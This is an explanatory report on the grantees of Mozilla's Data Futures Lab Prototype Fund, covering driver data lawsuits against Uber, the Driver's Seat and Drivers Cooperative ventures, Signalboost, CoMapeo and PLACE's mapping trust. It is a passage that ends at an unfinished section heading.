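# Mozilla's Data Futures Lab Prototype Fund: what its grantees built and what became of them

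## How the fund began, and its first three grants in 2021

The Data Futures Lab was a grant programme of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser. Between 2021 and 2023 the lab chose twelve projects, in three cohorts, and gave each up to $100,000 to test ways for groups of people to control data about themselves. One grantee ran a messaging service for protesters, another pooled records of how people in Swiss cities travel, and three worked with drivers for ride-hailing apps such as Uber. By November 2024 Mozilla had closed the lab as a separate programme.

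The lab started from a complaint that companies gather data about their customers and workers and set the terms on which they use it. A person can accept the terms or avoid the service, and in some places can ask to see their own file, but the people in a database have no collective say in how it is used. This matters because much of the data's value lies in the aggregate. One driver's trip history shows what that driver earned, while ten thousand might show how the company sets pay. Miguel Morachimo, a programme officer at Mozilla, spoke of "a vacuum for collective rights" in *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2024), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, one of the lab's funders.

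Mozilla's general term for the remedy was data stewardship, which means looking after data, and deciding who may use it, on behalf of the people it concerns. This can take several forms. For example, a supermarket with a loyalty card scheme keeps a record of everything a cardholder buys. The cardholder can obtain that record through a subject access request, a legal demand that a company hand over the data it holds about a person. The cardholder might then give the file to a university that studies diet, which is called data donation. Or a few thousand cardholders might form a data cooperative, an organisation they own jointly, where they pool their files and vote on whether a food manufacturer may use them. If they would rather not vote on every request, they could set up a data trust, in which trustees have a legal duty to manage the files for the cardholders' benefit or for a stated purpose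 such as public health.

Few working examples of alternative data governance existed when Mozilla took up the subject. *Shifting Power Through Data Governance* (van Geuns and Brandusescu, 2020), a survey of the field for Mozilla, drew on more than 250 texts and a database of more than 110 initiatives. It found overlapping definitions and little that looked able to grow. Its example of a data cooperative was Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of gig drivers that the lab later funded in 2022. Its example of a data trust was OpenCorporates, a public database of companies overseen by a trust, which van Geuns and Brandusescu admitted did not neatly fit their own definition. Trust law exists in only some countries, including Britain, the United States and Canada. "We don't know whether alternative data governance is the answer," they wrote, though they thought it was worth trying.

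The same paper, from September 2020, announced the new lab. Mozilla Foundation's *Champika Fernando will lead Mozilla's Data Futures Lab*, a 2021 post introducing the lab's first head, dates the launch to the previous autumn, but Mozilla also held an "official launch" in March 2021, at Mozilla Festival's session *Mozilla Data Futures Lab Launch* (2021). The first grants came between those two dates and totalled $300,000, for three projects in activism, labour and consumer rights. In *Signalboost is now part of Mozilla's DataFutures Lab* (2021), a developer of Signalboost, the activism project, put its award at $100,000, which would fit an even split.

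The name "Prototype Fund" seems to have come later. In 2021 Mozilla Foundation wrote of a "first round of grants", and the programme for Mozilla Festival's *Data Futures Lab* (2021) introduced "the first three grantees". Morachimo used the name in a July 2023 post for the Mozilla Foundation about that year's cohort.

### Worker Info Exchange

James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, secured a UK Supreme Court ruling that Uber drivers should have workers' rights. The organisation helps drivers get at the data that apps collect about them. (Mozilla's early announcement has it as "Platform Info Exchange".)

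Under the 2021 plan, each driver first gives the group a mandate to act for them. The group then sends the company subject access requests for many drivers at once. The legal basis is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 15 gives people access to their own data, and Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that seriously affect a person. A company may reasonably ask whether a driver agreed to a request sent by a third party, so in the first half of 2021 the group sent Uber a new batch that relied on an outside identity check, FIDO. Once the files arrive, analysts can compare them across drivers. The Mozilla Foundation expected this mass request to "pave the way for a worker-led data trust".

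Two court rulings in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, helped the plan. The Mozilla Foundation announced in its June 2021 progress report that a court had ordered Uber to reinstate and pay damages to six drivers it had wrongly dismissed based on automated decisions. In the other case, an Amsterdam court accepted that Worker Info Exchange could represent drivers and make access requests for them, and ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to hand over data and give some insight into their surveillance systems. The access ruling mattered more for the trust, because without it each driver would have had to request data alone. Mozilla was summarizing its own grantee's successes in a few lines, so its report is weak evidence of how much data the companies had to release. Mozilla also did not say whether Uber contested the dismissal case or appealed.

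In spring 2021, Worker Info Exchange began talks on who should control the data once it had been obtained. It wanted drivers to have the final say over data about them, but it also wanted to pool their files to work out how Uber's algorithms behave. These aims can conflict, because if each driver can veto each use, the pool may become too patchy to analyse, while if a committee decides, drivers may see their records used for purposes they dislike. One proposal was to give trade unions a share in decisions about collective use. The group also asked what training drivers and unions would need to decide sensibly.

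That proposal sits oddly with Mozilla's habit of calling Worker Info Exchange itself a "nonprofit trade union", since it treats the unions as separate bodies that would have to come in. The organisation's Dutch arm does not use the label either. In WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, the contract it offers to drivers, it describes itself as an independent non-profit that fights for data protection and "algorithmic transparency" for platform workers. "Campaign group" is nearer the mark. (The Dutch foundation is a separate legal body, and not necessarily the one that received Mozilla's money.)

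In June 2021 the data trust's design was still under discussion. Drivers' files were later used collectively in a lawsuit. In November 2025 the Dutch foundation sent Uber a letter before action, a formal warning of a claim, demanding that it stop using AI to vary drivers' pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's notice *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025). Litigation Finance Insider reported that Innsworth Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, had agreed to fund the case. The dispute had become a court claim by 2 September 2026, when van der Luit-Drummond (2026) reported the start of the action in *Uber drivers launch group action targeting black box pay algorithm*.

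The foundation WIE International is bringing a collective action on behalf of everyone who has driven at least one trip through Uber's driver app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom, according to the Dutch court register's extract of the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. That is about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

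The main complaint is that Uber's software sets the pay for each trip and picks the driver who gets it, with no human involved, in breach of Article 22. The foundation also alleges that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a legal basis and without telling them enough about it. It further alleges that Uber sent their data to the United States from August 2021 to November 2023 without the safeguards the law requires. The foundation wants Uber to stop the automated decisions and the training, destroy the data behind its pay models, and compensate the drivers.

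The estimate of lost pay uses data obtained through access requests, the method used in 2021, and no single driver could have produced it alone. Oxera, an economics consultancy that the foundation hired, compared records of actual trips. In the Dutch dataset, 48% of drivers ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337. The figures are provisional, and one side of a lawsuit paid for them. The data covers only drivers for whom somebody made a request, so it is not a random sample and may overrepresent drivers with grievances. Even on the claimant's own figures, the effect of the pay system is uneven, since slightly more than half of the Dutch drivers did not lose on balance.

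Uber rejects the allegations. It told reporters that it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's record of accepting or refusing trips to personalise pay, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. The Irish Examiner contrasted this with a 2023 remark by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about targeting trips to drivers according to "behavioural patterns that they're showing us". The remark does not flatly contradict Uber's denial, because it is about which drivers get which trips rather than the price, but the lawsuit covers both issues. The month before, the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €825 million for shutting drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequate notice, a grievance similar to the one in the 2021 dismissal case. Uber said it would appeal.

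A foundation that sues for drivers resembles a data trust in that one body acts for many people towards a stated end. But Dutch law gives the foundation standing to bring a collective claim, which differs from a trust's ongoing role of deciding who may use the drivers' records and for what. The extract of the writ contains no mention of a trust.

### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, the American consumer advocacy non-profit, used the same legal tool for a different group of people. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets California residents ask a company for a copy of the data it has collected about them. Few people will do that for dozens of companies, one at a time. The law also lets residents appoint an authorised agent to make these requests, and Consumer Reports wanted to be that agent.

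The procedure is similar to the one for drivers. A consumer gives permission, Consumer Reports sends the request, and the company has to answer as if the consumer had sent it. Early in 2021 Consumer Reports finished an open-source tool that automates the permission step. The Mozilla Foundation saw that the tool could also help show which companies are willing to comply, since an organisation that sends many requests can compare the responses.

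An agent that deals with hundreds of firms, each with its own procedure and its own idea of a full answer, will spend most of its time on correspondence. So Consumer Reports worked with other parties on the Data Rights Protocol, a technical standard for how consumers, agents and companies exchange requests and how companies deliver the data. Mozilla paid for this with a separate infrastructure grant in 2021. *Data Futures Lab*, Mozilla Foundation's list of grantees, gives the aims as faster answers, clear expectations about the type and amount of data that a company hands over, and a way to show in court what compliance looks like. The last could turn out to be the most useful, because a company can argue for a long time about whether its answer was good enough when nobody has written down what a good answer contains.

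The choice to fund a standard also followed the lab's research. In March 2021 the Mozilla Foundation had published interviews with more than twenty people who built or supported alternatives to the usual data economy. One recommendation was to fund "shared infrastructure" such as data schemas, privacy tools and legal templates.

The agent's work became a mobile app, Permission Slip, and its purpose shifted a little. The first announcement described a tool to help people see what data companies hold about them. Mozilla's later description puts permissions first. Users set what companies may do with their data, and the app also helps with requests on their behalf. This is probably more practical for individuals, but it does less for collective governance, because telling a company to stop using data does not by itself give consumers anything to pool.

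The original idea included pooling consumers' data. In 2021 Consumer Reports advertised for researchers and designers to write three to five case studies on what consumer data cooperatives might do in 2030, assuming that people could by then compel companies to share their data with a trusted third party. The Mozilla Foundation said each case study would take four to eight weeks. By June Consumer Reports was working on these narratives with Simply Secure, a design firm, and had widened the subject to "co-ops or trusts". The scenarios were hypothetical and involved no actual members or data. In its list of grantees, Mozilla credits Consumer Reports with the app and the protocol but has no entry for a cooperative.

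### Signalboost

Signalboost let activists send encrypted messages to large numbers of people through the messaging app Signal, without revealing anyone's phone number to others on the list. Its approach to data governance was much narrower than that of the other two grantees. It aimed to hold as little data as possible and keep it away from outsiders.

Signalboost relayed messages through shared phone numbers. As its developers explained in their technical guide, a server controlled a set of numbers, rented from the telecoms company Twilio for about a dollar a month each, and each number served as a "channel". People joined by sending the word JOIN to the number and left by sending LEAVE. When an organiser sent an ordinary message to the channel, the server forwarded it to all the subscribers from the channel's number. In a Signal group, by contrast, members could see one another's numbers,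 and a mass text message would have been unencrypted. Signalboost later added hotlines, which let subscribers write to the organisers anonymously and get a private reply.

The server that made the anonymity possible was also the weak point. Signal encrypts messages end to end, but here the server was one of the ends. It briefly decrypted each message and re-encrypted it for the subscribers, so whoever ran the server could read it. The server did not keep messages on disk, but it did store the subscriber list, which it needed to deliver them. A hostile police force would want a list of people who follow a protest channel.

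The developers were open about this risk and told worried users to run their own server. That moves the risk to another machine but doesn't remove it. Australian climate activists considered the idea in a forum thread, *SignalBoost*, and saw that their own administrators would then have access to the phone numbers. Colleagues they consulted were wary of hosting the numbers.

The grant supported two further attempts at the problem. A security engineer from Mozilla helped the team work out how to encrypt the stored numbers. This would protect them if a disk were stolen, but a running server would still have to be able to read its own list. The developers got as far as a design, judging by a branch with that name in Signalboost's code repository. The other attempt was a community audit, in which an independent third party or a group of users would check that Signalboost stored data securely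 and collected only what it needed. Of everything the three grantees proposed in 2021, this was perhaps the easiest way to give people some control over a service, because it needs no votes or trustees. However, an audit can only confirm what a server holds on the day of the inspection, and it can't protect the list from a later court order. In June 2021 the Mozilla Foundation still described the audit as a possibility that the team was exploring.

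By February 2021 more than 15,000 people had created or joined channels on the service, all through word of mouth, according to the developer who announced the grant. Local groups used it to organise supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, others used it to coordinate Black Lives Matter marches, and one channel served as a digital security hotline for democracy activists in Burma. The grant was meant to help the system keep up with demand.

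The Signalboost team spent much of its effort replacing the software that connected Signalboost to Signal. It planned to release its own version, signalc, during the Mozilla Festival in March 2021. It also aimed to match the old system's features and decide how much delay and how many crashes users could tolerate. The work plan, Signalboost's *signalc mvp* (2021), ended on 1 May with fourteen tasks closed and eight still open. In its June report, Mozilla promised the new library "soon".

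The maintainers stopped work that same month. The public notice came more than a year later, in August 2022. *Add tombstone to README* (aguestuser, 2022) added a statement to the top of the project's front page that they had "ceased all work on Signalboost in June of 2021". The notice gives no reason and no date for when the hosted service went offline. It points anyone who wants to revive the code to the unsolved bugs, with the warning "that way dragons lie". Mozilla's list of grantees, which includes awards from 2024, still describes Signalboost in the present tense.

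## The 2022 grants to two driver-owned cooperatives

The lab picked four more projects early in 2022. Mozilla Foundation offered each the usual grant of up to $100,000, access to its fellows and other experts, and support for giving users more control over data. Two of the projects worked on maps, and the other two were cooperatives of ride-hailing drivers. Driver's Seat, in Portland, Oregon, assumed that drivers would keep working for Uber, Lyft and the delivery apps, and pooled data about that work to help them earn more from it. The Drivers Cooperative, in New York City, wanted instead to compete with Uber by running a ride service that the drivers owned.

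### Driver's Seat

Many gig drivers work for several companies at once and find it hard to tell which pays best, or what they really earn per hour. Drivers checked in to the Driver's Seat app at the start of a shift and saw which companies were paying best nearby. With a driver's permission, the app connected to their gig company accounts and logged their time, miles and pay. At the end of the day it showed their earnings and trends, according to Orchi in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*, a profile for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative.

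In an early summary, the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library (2020) described the app's main benefit as showing drivers their hourly wage after expenses. For example, suppose a driver takes $180 in eight hours and covers 150 miles in a car that costs 40 cents a mile to run. The driver makes $22.50 an hour before expenses, but $15 after subtracting the $60 spent running the car. With figures like these from many drivers, the app could also compare drivers and suggest better hours or a better-paying company.

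Between September 2021 and December 2022, the app grew from 2,000 to more than 5,000 users, and it had tracked over five million trips since 2019. Drivers reported an average income gain of 13%. This is weak evidence because drivers reported the gains themselves, a funder published the figure without a comparison group, and drivers who gained nothing had less reason to keep using the app.

The app was free. The cooperative hoped to earn money from cities, which have many gig workers but can't get the companies' data. DRK Foundation, another funder, said the cooperative planned to sell its data to local and state governments for planning, policy and enforcement, and to pay the driver-owners dividends once it made a profit. Users who became members could share in the profits and serve on an elected board. This was the collective part of the design, since a board of drivers could in principle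 decide who bought records of drivers' work.

It is unclear how many users became members. The Platform Co-op Directory lists ten members, the same as the number of workers, but it also lists a cooperative founded in 2019 as having operated for eight years, so the member count may be wrong too.

Drivers had used the Driver's Seat app for political purposes before Mozilla's grant. In 2020 California voters passed Proposition 22, which let ride-hailing and delivery companies treat drivers as independent contractors, without a normal minimum wage or sick leave. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group that wanted the law overturned, studied its effects with the National Equity Atlas, a research project of the non-profit PolicyLink and the University of Southern California. McCullough, Dolber and colleagues (2022) had 55 drivers collect data with the app from 1 November to 12 December 2021,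 and compared their pay with what they would have earned as employees.

The drivers recorded more than 12,000 rides. They netted an average of $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits, according to Rideshare Drivers United's *Driver-Led Prop 22 Pay Study* (2022). The American Prospect called the same figure a median and put the deductions at $20.10 an hour. Drivers actually had more than $6.20 an hour left, because the lost benefits were ones an employee would have received, not money the drivers spent. The 55 drivers were volunteers working with a campaign group, a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the 1.3 million Californians who drove for these companies in 2020 and 2021. Still, the app logged rides as they happened, which is better than asking drivers to remember what they made.

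In 2022 Driver's Seat was expanding into three new markets and hiring its own engineers, according to a profile by the Mozilla Foundation. That September the Ford Foundation, one of its larger backers, approved a grant of $450,000 to run until July 2024 and labelled it a "tie off", the term foundations use for a last grant to an organisation. By March 2024 the cooperative's entry in the Platform Co-op Directory listed its stage as "reflection and introspection", and its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. Any income from selling data to cities doesn't seem to have been enough to support it.

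### The Workers' Algorithm Observatory and FairFare

Later in 2024, *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (Hsieh, Rao and colleagues, 2024) mentioned that Driver's Seat was now under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory. The observatory is a group of researchers from Princeton and two other American universities who build tools for gig workers and their unions.

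The app survives as Workers Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*. It is still free and still tracks earnings and mileage, and drivers can choose whether to contribute to research. Former users of the cooperative's app have to create new accounts. The App Store listing offers no membership, dividend or vote. The dividend depended on a profit, so losing it may not have cost drivers much. Losing the vote mattered more, because research participants can refuse to share data but can't vote out the people who decide what to study.

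Probably no one still works on the app. Its latest release notes are undated and describe small fixes, such as making the text on one screen legible. The app has too few ratings for Apple to display a score.

The observatory has been much more active with a separate tool, FairFare, which it developed with a Colorado drivers' union from 2023. FairFare measures Uber's "take rate", the share of a passenger's fare that the company keeps. Calacci, Rao and colleagues first proposed that drivers display a code in their cars that passengers could scan to report what they had paid (*FairFare*, 2025). Drivers objected that passengers might complain and get them removed from the app. So the researchers used Argyle, a company that retrieves people's pay records from their employers and gig apps. Its data on Uber trips included the price the passenger paid.

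To use FairFare, a driver consents, links an Uber account and answers a short survey about take rates before seeing their own. FairFare calculates the take rate by dividing Uber's fee by the passenger's price, excluding the tip. It doesn't have to wait for Uber to answer access requests, as Worker Info Exchange does in Europe. But it depends on Argyle, and a court could still order the researchers to reveal who took part.

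The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts held 76,625 rides going back to 2017. Uber's average take rate was 30%, lower than the 55% the drivers had guessed but higher than the 21% they thought fair. A few rides had take rates as high as 80%, and others were as low as 10%, Schwarz (2025) reported for Princeton in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*.

Organisers used the findings to argue for a Colorado law, in force since February 2025, that makes companies show drivers and passengers how each fare is split. They told the researchers that FairFare had helped shape the bill and get it passed. Calacci and colleagues acknowledged that this praise might be biased, since the organisers hoped to keep working with them and one of the researchers also worked part-time for the union.

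Control of FairFare's data is fairly centralised. Drivers can see their own records and have them deleted, but only the research team can access the whole database, and unions receive reports. As the argument over the codes shows, drivers and their union influenced what the researchers measured and how. They did so through a working relationship and have no formal right to that influence.

Even so, the university has kept the data in use. By December 2025, FairFare had collected records of four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts. Drivers in Seattle can claim compensation if a company wrongly removes them, and FairFare can print the 12 weeks of earnings records they need.

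### The Drivers Cooperative in New York

Erik Forman, a labour organiser, founded The Drivers Cooperative in 2020 with Ken Lewis, a driver, and Alissa Orlando, a former Uber manager. Each driver who joined received one share and one vote, and the cooperative took 15% of each fare, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). Forman told the Mozilla Foundation that drivers elected colleagues to hear both sides of a passenger's complaint, instead of leaving it to an algorithm. The cooperative hoped to release an open-source app that drivers elsewhere could use to start their own services.

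Its boldest offer was a guaranteed $30 an hour, launched in February 2022. Much of what is known about it comes from Khafagy (2024), *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, an investigation for the New York news site Documented. To qualify, a driver had to sign up for a shift of at least four hours, attempt every trip and reach the first pickup on time. The cooperative made up any shortfall, so if a driver's trips paid $100 over four hours, it added $20 to reach the guaranteed $120. It funded these payments from the 15% commission.

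The guarantee of $30 an hour before vehicle expenses applied only to paratransit, meaning pre-arranged trips for people with disabilities, according to John (2024), in *Innovator Update*, an interview with Forman for one of the cooperative's funders. Platform Cooperativism Resource Library's *How the Drivers Cooperative Is Helping Immigrant Workers Reclaim Their Power* presented it more broadly, as an offer to more than 9,000 members. Forman said in the interview that vehicle costs take about half of what drivers make, which would leave about $15 an hour. That is close to the $15 to $16 that Eleazar Becerra, a former driver and recruiter, gave Khafagy as the real figure, though Becerra had no pay slips to support it.

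The cooperative said it paid drivers $9,007,230 for trips and $225,117 in top-ups from February 2022 to November 2023. The top-ups come to about 2.5% of the trip payments. Perhaps most shifts reached $30 an hour without a top-up, few shifts qualified, or the cooperative failed to count hours that it should have. The totals don't include the hours worked, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

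The cooperative had trouble tracking those hours from the start. In 2021 it was using Limosys, dispatch software for limousine companies, which recorded trips but not how long a driver was on the road. If the driver with $100 of trips had spent three hours on them and another hour waiting, the cooperative would owe $20 if it counted all four hours, but nothing if it counted only the trips. Staff kept spreadsheets, and drivers later had to phone a call centre to report their hours. Steven Suway, then the cooperative's data engineer, told Khafagy that he had warned Forman several times that the data could not support the guarantee, and that Forman had replied, "None of that matters."

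The Drivers Cooperative set its drivers' pay but could not reliably measure their hours, whereas Driver's Seat logged hours for drivers whose pay it had no power over.

Three drivers told Khafagy they had not made $30 an hour, and several complained of late or missing payments. The cooperative's leaders replied that the guarantee was "very real", that they had since automated the payments, and that the new system had bugs to work out. Forman said that fewer than 1% of trips had payment problems.

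By then the cooperative had lost most of the people building its app. On 15 July 2022 the 11 members of the tech team resigned together, after the board refused their demand that Forman and Lewis step down for "perpetuating a toxic environment". Forman said only nine eventually left. The founders said those who quit had been underperforming. Forman attributed the conflict to class and race, saying the mostly white-collar engineers would not listen to working-class immigrant drivers. Forman also said the business had grown by half since they left.

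That explanation became less plausible in May 2023, when drivers also turned against Forman. Sixteen members of the elected driver board sent a letter of no confidence accusing Forman of abusing authority and mismanaging money. They said Forman had spent $2.4 million in loans and $800,000 in grants without the board's oversight, and that the cooperative was losing $50,000 a month.

The board of directors called the claim of losses "completely false" and said it set the budget on behalf of drivers, staff and independent directors. Forman said any member could inspect the accounts, though one former driver representative said Forman had refused to show them. The leadership attributed the letter to a contested board election and said most members no longer agreed with it. The bylaws gave the driver board only an advisory role on money, so it could not compel the leadership to act.

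Later research gives the drivers' financial complaint some support. In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, a case study based on interviews and internal messages, Tortorici (2026) found that the cooperative spent $600,000 on its app in 2022. In December 2023, a driver wrote in an internal chat that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers. Mozilla's maximum grant would have covered two months of these costs. The driver's estimate is unaudited, but it is hard to reconcile with the board's flat denial.

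Forman stepped down in October 2023, and the cooperative then lost the use of its app. Engineers kept control of the code and, with Forman, adapted it for drivers in other cities, while the New York cooperative stopped paying for the Google service that the app relied on. When Tortorici landed in New York in April 2024 and tried to book a ride from the airport, the app did not work. The members' shares and votes were little use without the money and skills to run the software. By that summer the cooperative had gone back to Limosys. The $30 guarantee was "on pause" by July, which Forman attributed to a push for profitability.

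Most of the cooperative's members rarely or never drove for it. It had recruited over 9,000 drivers by 2022 and later claimed 12,000. But in July 2024 Forman said the business had grown to support "more than 200 drivers", and Tortorici found fewer than 50 working full-time that summer and about 50 more driving part-time or occasionally.

Tortorici also found that many drivers cared most about better pay, reliable dispatch and steady earnings, while the leaders had wider political aims such as racial justice and climate action. Control of data does not appear among the drivers' priorities. Its absence is unsurprising, since the drivers were being paid late, but it is a problem for the lab's theory.

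The Drivers Cooperative has survived, but it is far from competing with Uber. Members elected a new board in September 2024, and by September 2025 the cooperative had regained access to its app and hoped to relaunch a ride-hailing service. Its home page, *Drivers steer our company*, describes a business that specialises in paratransit and non-emergency medical trips.

### The Colorado cooperative

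The Drivers Cooperative-Colorado is a separate organisation that started out using the New York engineers' software. It began offering rides on 29 August 2024 and launched publicly in September. Drivers pay $100 to join and keep 80% of each fare, according to Westword's *New Driver-Owned Rideshare App Goes Live, Pays Drivers Higher Wages*. Passengers get a receipt that shows the split. Westword's reporter requested an immediate ride, which no driver accepted in twenty minutes, but later got one by booking hours ahead. The receipt for that trip showed $15.94 for the driver and $3.99 for the cooperative.

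Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services* reported that the service closed in April 2025 because of technical faults. It reopened in July with software from TADA, a ride-hailing company from Singapore. Westword's *Driver-Owned Ridershare App Relaunches With Improved Service, Same Benefits for Drivers* reported that TADA owns the app's technology and receives 60 cents a trip from passengers. The drivers own the business and vote on its decisions. Using TADA's software spares them the engineering bills that nearly put the New York cooperative out of business, but leaves them dependent on an outside company for their app.

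The relaunch has not yet brought rapid growth. The cooperative had about 1,200 drivers in July 2025 and hoped for 8,000 to 10,000. In 2026 it still had roughly 1,200, with some 2,000 rides a month and 90 to 100 drivers available at any time, according to GEO's *Drivers Cooperative wants to treat drivers better, but faces one big challenge*, an extract from a report by the local news site Denverite. That is about 67 rides a day, or less than one per available driver.

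Like its New York counterpart, the cooperative is seeking public contracts for steadier work. It bid for one from the Regional Transportation District, Denver's public transport agency, in March 2026 and was still waiting for an answer in April, according to Hoodline's *Fed-Up Denver Drivers Launch Rebel Ride App To Take On Uber* (2026).

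## The 2022 grants for maps, and support for Indigenous data

The lab's other two prototype grants of 2022 went to mapping projects. Digital Democracy makes an app that Indigenous communities use to document their land, and PLACE photographs cities in Africa and on small islands. Digital Democracy leaves records on the devices of the people who made them, while PLACE gives its images to the national government and keeps a copy in a British trust. That year the lab also made an infrastructure grant to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that had written its own licence for recordings of its language.

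### Digital Democracy, Mapeo and CoMapeo

Digital Democracy's app, Mapeo, works without a phone signal. A user at a burial ground, hunting camp or oil spill can save an "observation" with the location, photographs and a description. The organisation has since renamed itself Awana Digital and replaced Mapeo with CoMapeo, which is built on the same principle.

To combine their records, members of a team connect their devices to one WiFi network, which doesn't need internet access. Each member taps "Start", and the app copies any data the other devices lack, according to Awana Digital's *Understanding How Exchange Works*, a draft guide to CoMapeo. The app encrypts the data and sends it only to devices in the same project. No company, including Awana Digital, runs a central server that collects the records.

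Two people in a forest village might photograph an illegal logging camp, with one saving ten observations on a phone and the other saving six on another. The village also has a laptop in the same project. After the three devices exchange data, each holds all sixteen observations, so the village would still have them all if one phone were lost.

Now a researcher from an environmental charity asks for the data. Awana Digital can't supply it because the company has no copy. Awana Digital's *Understanding Projects* explains that coordinators of a CoMapeo project can invite people and change settings, while participants can only contribute observations and tracks. If the owner of the first phone is the coordinator, that person decides whether to let the researcher's device in. Every member sees everything in a project, so the researcher would get all sixteen observations, plus anything new whenever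 the devices next exchanged data. A more cautious coordinator would instead use the laptop to write a report containing just the three photographs the researcher needs.

The roles control who joins a project but can't control what a member does with a copy, so the second villager, who can't invite anyone, could still let the researcher photograph the phone's screen.

If the village later regrets inviting the researcher, it can refuse further exchanges, but the researcher's device keeps the data it already has, and there is no server to switch off. Deleting the observations from the villagers' phones wouldn't remove them from a device that never synchronised again, because Mapeo passed on deletions only when two devices synchronised. Encryption doesn't help either, because the village gave the researcher's device permission to read the data.

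This is the drawback of a feature that the developers value. "So long as somebody has a copy, it won't get lost," Mauve Signweaver, Awana Digital's lead backend developer, told Chowdhury (2026) in *A Peek Behind the Scenes*. The best protection is to separate sensitive data before anyone copies it. Since October 2025, one device can hold several CoMapeo projects without mixing their data, so a village could keep its sacred sites in one project and the logging camps in another, and invite outsiders only to the second.

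Mozilla's grant to Digital Democracy was meant to help with both synchronisation and access. Synchronisation had "often been a bug-bear for users", according to Mozilla's *Welcoming PLACE, Driver’s Seat Coop, Drivers Coop and Digital Democracy*. The award was $100,000, according to *Digital Democracy named a member of the 2022 Mozilla Data Futures Lab* (Cartró Sabaté, 2022), which listed the planned work: a better peer-to-peer database, an easier process for synchronising it, new ways to manage access to data that isn't stored centrally, and training guides on responsible data management.

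CoMapeo now has a dedicated exchange screen and the two roles, which match the plan fairly well. It is unclear how much of this Mozilla paid for, since the software had other funders and was developed for several more years. Synchronisation still causes trouble. According to the draft guide, phones often drop a WiFi network that has no internet and switch to one that does, which is a problem for an app designed for places without internet. Another draft page, Awana Digital's *Inviting collaborators*, says that CoMapeo has difficulty when a large group tries to join at once.

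The best-known land-rights case linked to Mapeo is that of the Waorani, an Indigenous people in the Ecuadorian Amazon. A 2017 photograph shows Jorge Gaba, of the Waorani mapping team, using the app offline to consult an elder. In 2019 a provincial court ruled that Ecuador's government had not properly consulted the Waorani before offering their land to oil companies. Mozilla's grant came three years later, so it played no part. Maps can show a court what a community stands to lose, but this ruling was based on how the government had carried out the consultation, so the maps' contribution is hard to isolate.

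Awana Digital's *We partner with earth defenders to co-develop technology for social justice* gives totals of 800 active users and seven million hectares "mapped and defended", across 75 projects in 38 countries. By April 2026 Chowdhury described CoMapeo as growing "from hundreds of users to thousands". These figures are rough because Awana Digital doesn't track users by default or see the data they collect. It was working on anonymous usage statistics that people could agree to share. It also planned an iPhone version in 2026 and hoped to help communities protect 100 million hectares over the next few years, about fourteen times the total it had claimed so far.

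### PLACE and its legal trust

PLACE grew out of the property rights programme at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, in 2020. Its founder, the geographer Peter Rabley, had concluded that many fast-growing cities lacked images good enough to make detailed maps. PLACE photographs these cities from drones, aircraft and street level. Each pixel of its aerial images covers a square of ground about 5 centimetres wide, compared with 40 to 50 centimetres for a typical commercial satellite image. According to PLACE, the World Bank ran its housing models on the images of Accra and identified more than 25,000 homes in one district, just over 7,000 of which had roofs in poor condition.

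The government gets the images free and owns them. In return, it grants the permits for flying and photography, and lets PLACE keep a copy permanently and license it to others, according to *PLACE* (2024), a profile by the mapping blog Map Happenings based on interviews with PLACE's leaders. The permits are valuable because they can be slow to get. Rabley told the blog that one commercial survey company had waited 110 days for its own.

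The images reach users through four agreements. PLACE's American foundation first signs a memorandum with the government, then takes the pictures and transfers the rights to the government. The government licenses a copy to the PLACE Trust in London. The trust licenses the images to a trading company, which licenses them to users. PLACE wants users to be able to trust that every image has a government's consent.

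Christopher Keefe of PLACE said in Mozilla's *How PLACE is championing community ownership of maps* that the separate trust was meant to keep PLACE from abusing a monopoly as its collection grew. Keefe wanted control to be "ultimately in the hands of our Trustees". A separate trust might also survive if the foundation failed.

In practice the two overlap. The trust sits within a British company, ThisisPLACE UK, which PLACE's research licence describes as charitable. The directors of a charitable company normally serve as its trustees. Companies House, the British company register, records the appointments of Denise McKenzie, Monique Villa and Rhiannan Price. McKenzie also manages the trust and became a director of the trading company in 2022. Endole's *Thisisplace UK*, a later copy of the company's records, also links William Cobbett to the company, and Rabley to both the company and the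 trading company. So the founder, who runs the American foundation, also helps to run the body meant to keep it in check. PLACE has since added another trustee, Simon Musaeus.

The trust also has very little money of its own. In September 2024, ThisisPLACE UK had total assets of £44 and liabilities of £901. Those accounts don't cover the American foundation, which raises the grants, and the images may be worth far more than the balance sheet suggests. But if the foundation disappeared, ThisisPLACE UK couldn't pay for storage, lawyers and licensing for long.

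Mozilla's profile of PLACE doesn't list what the grant paid for. The money most likely went to legal and governance work rather than photography. Keefe talked about how slow it was to draft licences and membership agreements, and PLACE registered ThisisPLACE UK in August 2022, about six months after the award. PLACE has since published its agreements for others to copy. Mozilla was one of several funders, along with the Omidyar Network, the Rockefeller Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, so the trust might well have been set up without Mozilla's grant.

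#### Who can use the images

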